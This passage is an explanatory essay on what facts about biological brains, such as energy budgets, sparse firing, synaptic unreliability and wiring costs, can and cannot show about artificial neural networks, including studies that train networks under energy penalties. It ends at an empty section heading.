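# What Biological Brains Can and Cannot Tell Us About Artificial Neural Networks

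## What can a brain tell us about an artificial network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Such networks underlie nearly all current AI systems, including language models such as ChatGPT. Their earliest designers loosely modeled them on the nerve cells of animal brains, and brains remain the only other networks known to learn, plan and pursue goals. People therefore often look to brains first when they want to know how much energy and computation a capable machine should need, how much experience it must have before it can do a job well, whether it will end up with the same design trade-offs as a brain, and what goals it will acquire.

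But a brain is only one kind of example. It is made of living cells and evolved under pressures that may be absent in a data center, so only some facts about brains carry over to machines. Working out which ones do requires some vocabulary from both fields and care about what kind of claim each fact can support.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialized for sending and receiving signals. The human brain contains about 86 billion of them, according to a count cited in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Branches called dendrites receive signals from other neurons, and a long fiber, the axon, carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it by keeping the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches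 a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and an electrical pulse called a spike, or action potential, travels down the axon. Each spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second.

The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. A spike arriving there can trigger the release of chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells, and animals do much of their learning through these changes. Most estimates put the number of synapses in a human brain between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

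This picture leaves out chemicals that spread more widely and affect whole groups of neurons, direct electrical connections between some cells, and cells other than neurons that may take part in the processing. Carlsmith's conversations with experts convinced him that neuroscientists still understood very little about how brains process information. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

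### Units, weights and training

An artificial unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function. One popular function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which corresponds better to a neuron's firing rate than to a single spike. The artificial weights correspond roughly to synaptic weights. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next.

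A network gets its weights through training. It processes an example, and the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, engineers usually freeze the weights and put the network to use, a stage they call inference. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the network. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify one picture. Training it took about 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as many.

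Those operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on real numbers, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Similarly, a joule is a unit of energy and a watt is one joule per second, so a brain that runs on roughly 20 watts uses about 20 joules every second, or about half a kilowatt-hour a day.

A FLOP/s figure for the brain estimates how much arithmetic per second a computer would need to do the same tasks. It does not assume that neurons do arithmetic. The figure also leaves out other resources, such as memory bandwidth. A processor that cannot fetch data from memory fast enough sits idle, however many FLOP/s it can perform.

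### What artificial networks took from neuroscience

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces the major advances in AI to discoveries about the brain. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts modeled the neuron as a logic gate, and in 1958 Rosenblatt turned that model into a learning machine, the perceptron. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex led to Fukushima's layered network of 1980 and then to LeCun's convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision.

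*What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) examines the same history and finds that brain research contributed much less to artificial intelligence. A convolutional network applies identical filters at every position in an image. Hubel and Wiesel's first paper had already contradicted this assumption of uniformity, since the patches of the visual field to which their cells responded varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The assumption was still useful because sharing one set of weights across the whole image left the network with far fewer weights to learn. Gershman makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward. Sutton and Barto had much the same data on animal learning in 1981 as in 1990, but they produced a successful model of it only after they had worked out the engineering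 problem.

Other parts of modern AI have no clear biological model. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) explains that backpropagation needs the error signal to travel back through the same weights as the forward signal, but synapses generally work in one direction. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) notes that brains, unlike artificial networks, run continuously, with no clear division between learning and use phases. Artificial networks also mostly run on digital chips that work in step with a clock and keep memory apart from processing, whereas neurons and synapses both store and process information.

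So the fact that artificial networks were partly inspired by brains is a poor reason to expect the two to behave alike. Even on the account that gives neuroscience more credit, engineers borrowed a few ideas and replaced nearly everything else.

### Five uses of a fact about brains

People put facts about brains to at least five uses, and the same fact can serve several of them.

- A *proof of possibility* treats the brain as evidence that something can exist at all. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue this way when they call the human brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible".
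- A *sufficiency bound* adds a quantity: a brain can hold a conversation on 20 watts, so 20 watts is enough for some system to hold a conversation.
- A *necessity bound* turns the same quantity into a minimum, so that no system of any design could hold that conversation on less than 20 watts.
- A *point estimate* takes the brain's figure as the best guess for the machine's, as when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer needs 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second to do the work of a retina, and scaled this up to 10<sup>14</sup> for a whole brain.
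- A *design regularity* concerns form: brains economize on wiring, so an artificial network for which wiring is costly should economize on it as well.

In *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, Akarca cites the classic source for the last of these, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who proposed more than a century ago that nervous systems conserve material, space and time.

### Why "enough" is easier to show than "required"

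A sufficiency bound is a claim that at least one system can do a task with a given amount of some resource. The brain is such a system, so a single good measurement of it establishes the claim. A necessity bound is a claim about every possible system, including designs nobody has thought of yet, so no measurement of a brain can establish it.

Carlsmith uses the example of building a bridge across a river when you know of only one bridge like it. If that bridge is made of bricks, you can count them, and if there are 100,000, you know that 100,000 is enough. But you can't tell from that count whether 60,000 would do, because that depends on how bridges work in general.

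The necessity bound is false for some tasks. A pocket calculator can multiply long numbers using power from a small solar cell, far less than a brain uses to do the same multiplication with pencil and paper. Defenders of the stronger bound need a reason to think that the brain's way of doing a task is close to the best way. Akarca points out that survival favors animals that use energy well, so evolution often finds very efficient solutions. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and take up most of its resources, though Carlsmith did not investigate that claim. Even if evolution did come close to an optimum, it was an optimum for tissue that has to grow from a single cell and stay alive throughout, constraints that don't apply to a chip.

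The sufficiency bound has limits too. It is firmest in units that apply directly to brains, such as watts or years of experience. Stating it in FLOP/s requires a conversion, which can be wrong. The bound also covers only running the finished system. Training ResNet-152 took a billion times as many operations as it needs to classify one picture, and a brain's 20 watts likewise leave out the evolution that produced it. Finally, the bound implies that some system would suffice, but people may not know how to build it. Carlsmith gives this warning about his own estimates, which assume the right software. He says that software may be very hard to create.

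### From a fact to an expectation

Every inference from brains to machines involves four steps, stated or not: starting from a measured fact about brains, explaining why brains are that way, checking that the same cause acts on the machine in question, and forming an expectation about the machine. The two middle steps are most of the argument when the inference is about a design regularity, but they are easy in a proof of possibility, because the brain does what it does by physical processes and the same physics governs chips.

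Philosophers who study analogy have found that listing resemblances is not enough to support a conclusion. So an argument from brains to artificial networks can't skip the middle and just note that both have units and connections and learn from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument for life on Mars that starts from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but freezing counts against life, so the closer resemblance makes the argument weaker. The strength of an analogy depends on how the shared features bear on the conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse accordingly required that the shared features be causally linked, in the known case, to the further feature that the argument projects onto the new one. Paul Bartha later required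 a clear connection of some kind in the known case, and reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new one. Bartha's two requirements correspond closely to the explanation and the check.

Hesse's rule may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. He guessed that lightning would also be drawn to pointed metal, though no known cause connected this property to the other twelve. The guess was good, but he concluded from it only that somebody should do the experiment. An unexplained fact about brains can likewise be a reason to run an experiment on an artificial network.

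The explanation is usually the hardest part to get right. Neuroscientists can often measure what a circuit does without knowing what it is for. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this difficulty in 2017 by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor that they could observe and alter at will. According to Carlsmith, the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processed information.

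### One inference worked through

Brains fire sparsely, meaning only a small fraction of neurons spike at any moment. A neuron in the cortex fires about 0.1 times a second, according to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, though other estimates are as high as several spikes a second. Should we expect most units in artificial networks to be silent at any moment too?

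The essay explains sparse activity by the energy it saves. Spikes use a lot of energy, and a neuron's consumption rises roughly in proportion to its firing rate, so evolution favored brains that need few spikes. Zador and colleagues add that sparse activity carries more information per spike and is more robust to noise. The difference matters because a coding advantage might carry over to any hardware, while energy savings have to be checked for each chip.

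Suppose energy is the reason. The closest thing to a silent neuron in an artificial network is an activation of zero. Multiplying a weight by zero contributes nothing to the total, so an ideal chip would skip the multiplication and would not even fetch the weight from memory. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) gives the ideal gain as a formula,

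$$f_{\rm sparse} = \frac{f_{\rm dense}}{1-\rho},$$

where *f* is the chip's throughput and ρ is the share of activations that are zero. With nine in ten at zero, the chip would work ten times as fast.

Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which fall far short of the ideal. A GPU carries out the same operation on many numbers at once, so skipping a multiplication tends to leave part of the chip idle without freeing it for other work. Zeros in irregular places also add work, because the system has to keep track of where they are. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, finds that this tracking can cancel the energy savings unless the chip and software suit the pattern of zeros. Intel's Loihi 2, by contrast, is a neuromorphic chip, meaning that its design imitates features of the brain. It computes only when a spike arrives, so its energy use rises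 with activity, much as a brain's does.

The second part of the check is whether training penalizes energy use. Spikes took a lot of energy for animals to produce, and natural selection acted on that energy use. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which doesn't include energy use unless an engineer adds it. Even if a network runs on a chip where every activation uses energy, training might not push its units to be less active.

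The brain's energy use gives us reason to expect sparse activity in an artificial network if the network's hardware uses more energy when more units are active and something in the training or design penalizes activity. We can't draw that inference for a network that engineers train on prediction error alone and run on GPUs.

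## Where does the brain's energy go, and what does it give up to save energy?

The case for sparse firing rested on the claim that spikes use a lot of energy. Neuroscientists have quantified that claim with energy budgets, which divide the brain's energy use among spikes, synapses, resting upkeep and other processes. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. It also stores very little fuel, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (Larios, Sullere and Gu, 2025), so the blood must constantly deliver glucose and oxygen. A budget helps identify the processes where savings would have mattered most.

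### How to build an energy budget

Cells get their energy from ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it breaks apart. Burning one molecule of glucose yields about 30 ATP molecules. Most of the brain's ATP goes to the membrane pumps, which keep sodium concentrated outside the cell and potassium inside it. Karbowski (2014) explains in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* that each pump cycle uses one ATP to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in. Electrical signals let sodium in, and the pumps have to remove it afterward. Dividing the number of sodium ions that enter during a signal by three therefore gives the signal's energy use in ATP.

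For a spike, the count comes from basic physics. A cell membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, so the least charge that can change its voltage is the capacitance times the voltage change. A real spike lets in more sodium than this minimum because some potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, and the two currents partly cancel. The energy use of a neuron's spikes is then

$$\text{ATP per second} = r \times \frac{k\,C\,\Delta V}{3e},$$

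where *r* is the firing rate, *C* the capacitance, Δ*V* the voltage change, *e* the charge on one sodium ion, and *k* a correction for the overlap between the two currents.

Similar counts give the ATP needed for the currents that flow into the receiving cell at a synapse (postsynaptic currents), for the sodium that leaks into a resting neuron, and for releasing and recycling chemical transmitters. Housekeeping is the ATP the cell uses for everything else, such as replacing worn-out molecules.

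In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) applied this method to rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Assuming that neurons fire four times a second on average, they estimated that spikes use 47 percent of signaling energy, postsynaptic currents 34 percent and resting potentials 13 percent.

### Why synapses overtook spikes

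That budget set the overlap correction *k* to 4, a value from experiments on the squid giant axon. In 2009 Carter and Bean measured the overlap in mammalian cortical neurons and found that sodium entry was only 24 percent above the minimum, so *k* was 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell put the new value into the old calculation in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (2012).

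Multiplying the 47 units for spikes by 1.24/4 leaves about 15, which lowers the total from 100 to about 68. Spikes then account for about 22 percent of the total, and postsynaptic currents, still at 34 units, account for 50 percent. Howarth and colleagues' full recalculation gives almost the same shares.

A more recent review, *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), attributes an even smaller share of the energy to spikes. Its percentages are of all the energy that grey matter uses, including housekeeping, whereas the two earlier budgets cover only signaling energy.

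| Process | 2001 budget | 2012 revision | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 9% |
| Postsynaptic currents | 34% | 50% | 49% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Transmitter release | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Transmitter recycling | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Housekeeping | left out | left out | 11% |

Evidence from brain development also links the brain's energy use to its synapses. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) compares glucose use with synapse density as brains grow. Both change a great deal, but the energy used per synapse stays nearly constant within a species and brain region. In primate cortex, it is between 160,000 and 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second.

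These energy budgets are still rough estimates. With housekeeping included, Howarth and colleagues predict that rat grey matter uses 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, while measurements range from 33 to 50. They attribute the gap mainly to housekeeping, which earlier studies had estimated at anywhere from 25 percent of energy use in rodent cortex to 50 percent in the whole brain. The share of energy that each process uses also differs by region. In the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, maintaining resting potentials uses 54 percent of signaling energy because the region contains enormous numbers of tiny neurons with long axons. In white matter, signaling uses only 18 percent of the total energy.

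Firing uses more energy than the table's smaller share for spikes suggests. That share includes only the energy needed to generate a spike and send it along the axon, but the same spike also triggers transmitter release and postsynaptic currents at thousands of synapses. Any estimate of how much firing a brain can sustain has to include the energy used at those synapses.

### How many spikes can the human cortex afford?

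Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used measurements of the energy consumed by the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, to work out how much neural firing that energy could support.

Brain scans show that a gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. For 475 grams of cortex, at 30 ATP per glucose, that comes to 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> molecules of ATP a minute. Experiments with drugs that block the sodium pump suggest that pumping accounts for about half of this, or 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Lennie estimated that 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> of that goes to maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and of glia, the non-neuronal cells that support them. After rounding, that leaves 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> ATP a minute for spikes and their consequences, or about 13 percent of what the cortex uses.

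He then estimated the cost of one spike by scaling up the rat figures. An average human cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synapses, and he assumed that half of them fail to transmit on any given spike. The postsynaptic currents that a spike triggers use 1.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> ATP, and carrying the spike through the cell and along the axon uses another 9.2 × 10<sup>8</sup>. Pumping back all the ions that one spike moves takes about 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> ATP in total. With 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> neurons in the cortex, the sustainable rate is

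$$\frac{3.9\times10^{20}}{60\times(2.2\times10^{9})\times(1.9\times10^{10})}\approx 0.16\ \text{spikes per second per neuron},$$

or one spike every six seconds.

The weak point of this calculation is the 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which is a small difference between two large estimates. If Lennie overestimated the energy used at rest by 10 percent, the energy left for spikes grows by a third and the rate rises to about 0.21 spikes a second. He also took the energy needed to carry a spike from the 2001 budget, including its squid correction. Using the mammalian value instead reduces the energy per spike by nearly 30 percent and raises his original rate to about 0.22. Lennie also tried a set of fairly extreme assumptions, all of which lowered the energy per spike or raised the energy available, and got 0.94. The result could easily be off by a factor of two, and perhaps by more, but it's hard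 to reach the four spikes a second assumed for rodents.

Human cortical neurons may really fire less often than those of rats. By Lennie's estimates, a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in rat cortex, while a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If larger neurons need more energy for each spike but get about the same supply, they have to fire less often. Electrode recordings may also make cortex look more active than it is, since the neurons that fire spontaneously are the easiest to find.

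### From expensive spikes to sparse codes

An average of 0.16 spikes a second implies a sparse code only if some neurons fire much faster than that, because the same average could come from every neuron firing once every six seconds. Neurons in monkeys working on a task can fire at up to 100 spikes a second for short periods, and if some neurons fire that fast, most of the others have to be nearly silent. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal. At that rate, the energy supply supports 1 active neuron in 312, with the rest completely silent.

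Energy supply limits how often cortical neurons can fire. A tenfold increase in their average firing rate would more than double the cortex's energy use. At 1.8 spikes a second per neuron, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body does.

Energy also affects which neural code is best. Suppose a brain area has to represent about 100 different things. It could use 100 neurons and activate one at a time, or use 15 neurons and activate two at a time, which gives 105 possible pairs. The smaller group uses less energy at rest but needs twice as many active neurons. If each neuron uses 1 unit of energy at rest and activity adds 10 units per active neuron, the large group uses 100 + 10 = 110 units and the small one uses 15 + 20 = 35, so the denser code uses much less energy. If activity adds 100 units per active neuron,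 the totals are 200 and 215, and the sparser code uses slightly less.

Lennie estimates that a neuron uses more than 100 times as much energy when signaling strongly as when resting. In two published models that weigh these energy demands more carefully, one of them Attwell and Laughlin's, the optimal share of active neurons is between 1 and 4 percent. If 3 percent of neurons in the active regions were firing strongly, the brain would have enough energy to keep less than a tenth of the cortex active at once. Lennie suggests that this is one reason animals need selective attention, since the brain has to direct its limited energy to the regions a task requires.

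The energy explanation for sparse firing holds up fairly well for human cortex, where the supply seems too small to support denser firing. But it depends on the total supply being nearly fixed and on active neurons using far more energy than silent ones.

### Computation and communication

The budgets so far divide energy use by cellular process. Levy and Calvert (2021) instead divided it by function in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They estimated that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for communication. Both figures count only energy delivered to the cortex as ATP, so they add up to far less than the 20 watts of glucose the whole brain takes in.

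The result depends heavily on what counts as computation. In *Brain power*, a commentary published with the paper, Balasubramanian (2021) distinguishes computation from communication. Communication moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does when it carries signals from the eye, while computation transforms an input into an output. Under Levy and Calvert's definition, each neuron estimates or predicts some hidden variable from its inputs and encodes the answer in the time between its spikes. Balasubramanian considers this definition general enough to cover other accounts of what neurons do, such as treating them as logic gates. He also advises researchers to carefully examine the assumptions about what counts as computation.

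That advice seems right, because the ratio moves a great deal with the accounting. An earlier analysis by Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 percent of a neuron's costs to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. And if we took the 2012 budget for rat cortex and counted all postsynaptic currents as computation, the two categories would come out about equal. So it would be unwise to quote "35 times" as a plain fact about brains. (Levy and Calvert also find that a neuron's computation uses about 10<sup>8</sup> times more energy than the physical ideal, a comparison that belongs with the question of what limits future machines.)

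Levy and Calvert's framework makes a testable prediction about how many input synapses a neuron should have. They calculated how many bits a neuron processes per joule as this number changes. More inputs allow a better estimate but use more energy. Sending a spike also uses a lot of energy, so it is efficient for a neuron to gather a good deal of evidence before it fires. The best number of inputs therefore depends on the energy used both to process inputs and to send spikes. Bits per joule peak when the number of input synapses, multiplied by the fraction that transmit successfully, is about 2,000, close to the value they derive from data.

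A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each work a fifth of the time, which gives 2,000 working at a time on average, would fit. Lennie's figures, 17,500 synapses with half of them working, give 8,750. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that evolution maximized this particular quantity until neuroscientists agree more closely on the inputs to the calculation.

### A direct test in hungry mice

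None of these calculations shows that a brain loses anything when it saves energy. Testing this requires reducing an animal's energy supply and observing its brain. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, did this with adult male mice. They restricted the animals' food for two to three weeks, until each weighed 85 percent of its starting weight, and compared them with mice that ate freely. The researchers let all the mice eat until full before each recording, to measure the effects of long-term scarcity rather than immediate hunger.

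The researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while awake mice watched a film of natural scenes. In the food-restricted mice, excitatory currents at synapses were 29 percent smaller, as was the amount of ATP needed to reverse them. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cells used ATP more slowly. However, the neurons' firing rate did not change.

The neurons kept firing at the same rate because two other properties changed. Their electrical resistance rose by 22 percent, so the same current produced a larger change in voltage. Their resting voltage also moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. A smaller input could therefore still trigger a spike, but a random fluctuation could too.

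Neurons in this part of the brain each respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. In the food-restricted mice, they responded to a range of angles 32 percent broader than normal, and the mice were worse at telling similar images apart. This loss of precision was associated with low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. Giving food-restricted mice extra leptin restored the precision.

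This is much better evidence for a trade-off than an energy budget, because energy use and precision fell together in the same animals and the experimenters could reverse the loss. Stress is an unlikely explanation, because stress hormones did not differ between the groups.

The same laboratory later repeated the protocol with female mice and found no significant fall in either energy use or precision. Both measures did fall, but by less than in males. ATP use slowed by 12 percent in females and 24 percent in males, and selectivity for angle fell by 13 percent and 27 percent. The study had too few animals to compare the sexes directly or to rule out a smaller effect in females. Leptin fell by 72 percent in males but only 28 percent in females, and the fall in females was not statistically significant. This difference fits the idea that leptin signals to the cortex when to save energy.

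The male mice also complicate the argument that limited energy leads to sparse firing. When food ran short, their visual cortex saved energy at the synapses rather than by firing less, and its signals became noisier as a result. Evolution may have favored low firing rates over millions of years, but within an animal's lifetime a shortage can reduce precision without changing the number of spikes. An energy limit may therefore not have one characteristic effect on a network, whether biological or artificial.

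### Speed, wiring and reliability

Brains also give up speed. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* reports that a neuron would transmit the most information per second if it fired about 250 times a second. To transmit the most information per molecule of ATP, it should fire fewer than 10 times a second. The article's average for actual firing rates, four spikes a second, and Lennie's lower average are both much closer to the second figure.

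Axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the volume of the cortex in mice and cats, according to Karbowski. The energy a spike needs to travel along an uninsulated axon rises with the axon's surface area, so short, thin axons save energy as well as space. Most connections in the brain are local, with sparse links between distant regions. Even so, any two cortical neurons are only a few connections apart, according to *Making BREAD*.

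But thin axons carry signals slowly, and those within the cortex are only 0.2 to 0.3 micrometers wide. On long routes, the brain wraps many axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. Karbowski concludes that no arrangement could be best for connectivity, function and resource use at once, so the cortex is a compromise. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* similarly suggests that brains probably sacrifice some computing power to limit their size and energy use.

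The brain also gives up some reliability. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse releases its transmitter only about 20 percent of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. Each failure avoids the postsynaptic current, the largest item in the later energy budgets, although the neuron has already used energy to send the spike. A neuron with thousands of inputs can often do without any particular one. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* supports this explanation with a model network that recognizes objects in images.

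These compromises make it risky to explain any feature of the brain by energy alone. An axon may be thin because thin axons save energy, save space, or both, and an engineer with plenty of space but little energy would need to know which. Researchers can separate these pressures more easily in artificial networks, for instance by adding an energy penalty during training, as in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*.

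### How much extra energy does hard thinking use?

If the brain's energy supply is nearly fixed, concentrating hard should barely change its total energy use. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed brain-imaging evidence and concluded that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5 percent more energy than rest. Larios and colleagues explain that blood vessels direct more blood to the busiest areas while total blood flow to the brain stays roughly constant. Activity in some other regions falls during a task and recovers afterward.

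Increases within a single region are larger. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, cite measurements in which visual stimulation raised ATP production in the human visual cortex by 12 to 17 percent. Lennie estimated that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons in the visual cortex were active, using scans in which glucose use was 50 percent higher with a flickering pattern than in darkness. Both measurements could be right, because stimulated brain tissue takes up more glucose without a matching rise in oxygen use, and glucose yields far less ATP when the cell does not burn it fully. But if ATP production rises by less than Lennie assumed, even fewer neurons can be active than he estimated.

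A five percent increase could still have mattered to our ancestors, because over 20 days of continuous effort it adds up to a day of the brain's normal energy use. Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that he considers mental fatigue a mechanism that evolved to limit this extra energy use, rather than a sign that the brain has run out of energy.

If we use the brain to show how much power is enough for a mental task, we have to count all 20 watts it uses, not only the 1 watt, or 5 percent, that hard thinking adds. The 1 watt is the difference between two states of an active brain. A resting brain is already recalling, planning and regulating the body, and its neurons can respond to a task only because it is using energy to hold them near their threshold.

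## Do energy and wiring costs make artificial networks more brain-like?

The hungry mice lost precision in one part of the brain when energy ran short. Researchers can't raise mice under a hundred different energy limits or remove the limit altogether, but they can easily do both with artificial networks. They train some networks with a penalty on energy use or wiring and others without it, then look for brain features that appear only in the networks with the penalty. If such a feature appears without anyone building it in, the need to save energy or wiring may explain why brains have it. That would also be a reason to expect the feature in a machine under the same constraint.

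### How to put a price on energy

These experiments add a cost to the task error that ordinary training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda \times \text{cost}.$$

The cost can be the network's total activity, the strength of its connections, the length of its wiring, or anything else the experimenter can calculate. The number λ sets how much the cost counts relative to the error. With λ at 0.01, a change that adds ten units of cost lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than 0.1. With λ at zero, the cost has no effect. If λ is very large, the network with the lowest loss has almost no connections or activity and fails at its task.

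Brains have something closer to a fixed energy budget than a price on energy, but the two are equivalent in the synapse model in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (2026). In that model, the exchange rate is the "shadow price" of energy, which is how much the objective would improve if the budget were slightly larger. Nobody knows the right exchange rate for a real brain, or exactly what the cost term should contain. According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), the cost term probably depends on the number of spikes and the strength of connections. Machine-learning engineers already use terms of this form, which they call regularization, often for reasons unrelated to energy.

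### Penalizing long connections

A simple wiring cost multiplies the strength of each connection by its length and adds up the results:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\,d_{ij},$$

where *w* is the weight between two units and *d* the distance between them. A connection of length 10 then has to reduce the error ten times as much, per unit of strength, as a connection of length 1. Training weakens the long connections that fall short and keeps the few that are worth their cost.

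In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a more elaborate version of this penalty, which also accounts for how signals travel through the whole network. The networks were recurrent, so their units feed back into one another and can hold information over time. Each unit had a position in a virtual three-dimensional space. The task was a simplified maze in which the network had to remember the goal and choose the shortest route to it.

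The trained networks had several features of primate cortex. Their units formed modules, groups with many internal connections and few external ones. They were also small-world networks, in which most connections are local but a signal can get from any unit to any other in a few steps. Some units became hubs with many connections, and units with similar functions ended up near each other. Individual units also responded to mixtures of information, such as the goal and the next move, instead of specializing in one kind. A University of Cambridge press release describes this mixed coding as the more surprising result.

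The penalty directly discourages long connections, so finding few of them is not very informative. The match with cortex on several features at once is more informative, because the penalty has no term for hubs or mixed coding. A follow-up, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024), extended the method to other tasks and to networks that communicate by spikes, and again found that spatial constraints promoted modularity.

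### Penalizing activity

In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali and colleagues (2022) removed the task error and trained networks only to save energy. Each network saw sequences of ten handwritten digits in counting order, starting at a random digit and returning to zero after nine. Each of the 784 pixels drove one unit. Training could change only the connections between units, so the network could not learn to ignore the images.

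If *x* is the input a unit gets from its pixel and *p* the input it gets from other units, its total input is *a* = *p* + *x*. The loss was the average size of that total over *N* units and *T* images:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_{i,t}|.$$

To lower this loss, the other units have to cancel the pixel with a signal based on earlier images, which amounts to a prediction. After a 4, for example, a trained network inhibited the units whose pixels usually light up for a 5. Neuroscientists call this predictive coding, and the theory is that the brain suppresses the input it expects and mainly processes surprises.

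The units also divided into groups, with about 17 carrying predictions and about 550 signaling errors, responding differently when a digit appeared out of order. The prediction units were mostly at the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always dark and the units would otherwise have had little to process. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network's predictions stopped improving as the sequence went on. Disabling the same number of other units made little difference.

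Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing this loss is almost the same as predicting the input, so the networks unsurprisingly learned to predict. The division of labor is more interesting because the loss doesn't require it. It was less pronounced when the researchers replaced the digits with small color photographs. On average, only about two of those networks' 3,072 units carried predictions, although disabling them still had a strong effect.

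The results depended heavily on what the researchers penalized. When they penalized only the units' output, the closest equivalent to spikes, training silenced the units with strong, indiscriminate inhibition. Activity fell, but the signals passing through the connections grew so much that total energy use was higher, and the networks made no sharp predictions. Counting only spikes would therefore have missed the main result.

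### When does unreliability save energy?

Real synapses often fail to transmit. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021) made artificial synapses unreliable too. Each synapse transmitted with probability *p* and strength *m*, so its average strength was *p* × *m*, which they used to measure energy consumption. They trained the networks to recognize digits, with a standard penalty on large weights.

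In one version, *p* rose at synapses where a change would strongly affect the error and fell at the rest. These networks extracted more information about the digit per unit of energy than networks with fully reliable synapses. But when every synapse had the same fixed probability, set to match the average in the first version, the networks did worse than the reliable ones. So the energy saving came from making a small number of important synapses reliable and letting the others fail.

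That is a useful correction to the idea that brains save energy simply by being noisy. It is weaker evidence about the effects of energy costs, because the researchers built in both the unreliable synapses and the rule for adjusting them.

### Is the cost responsible?

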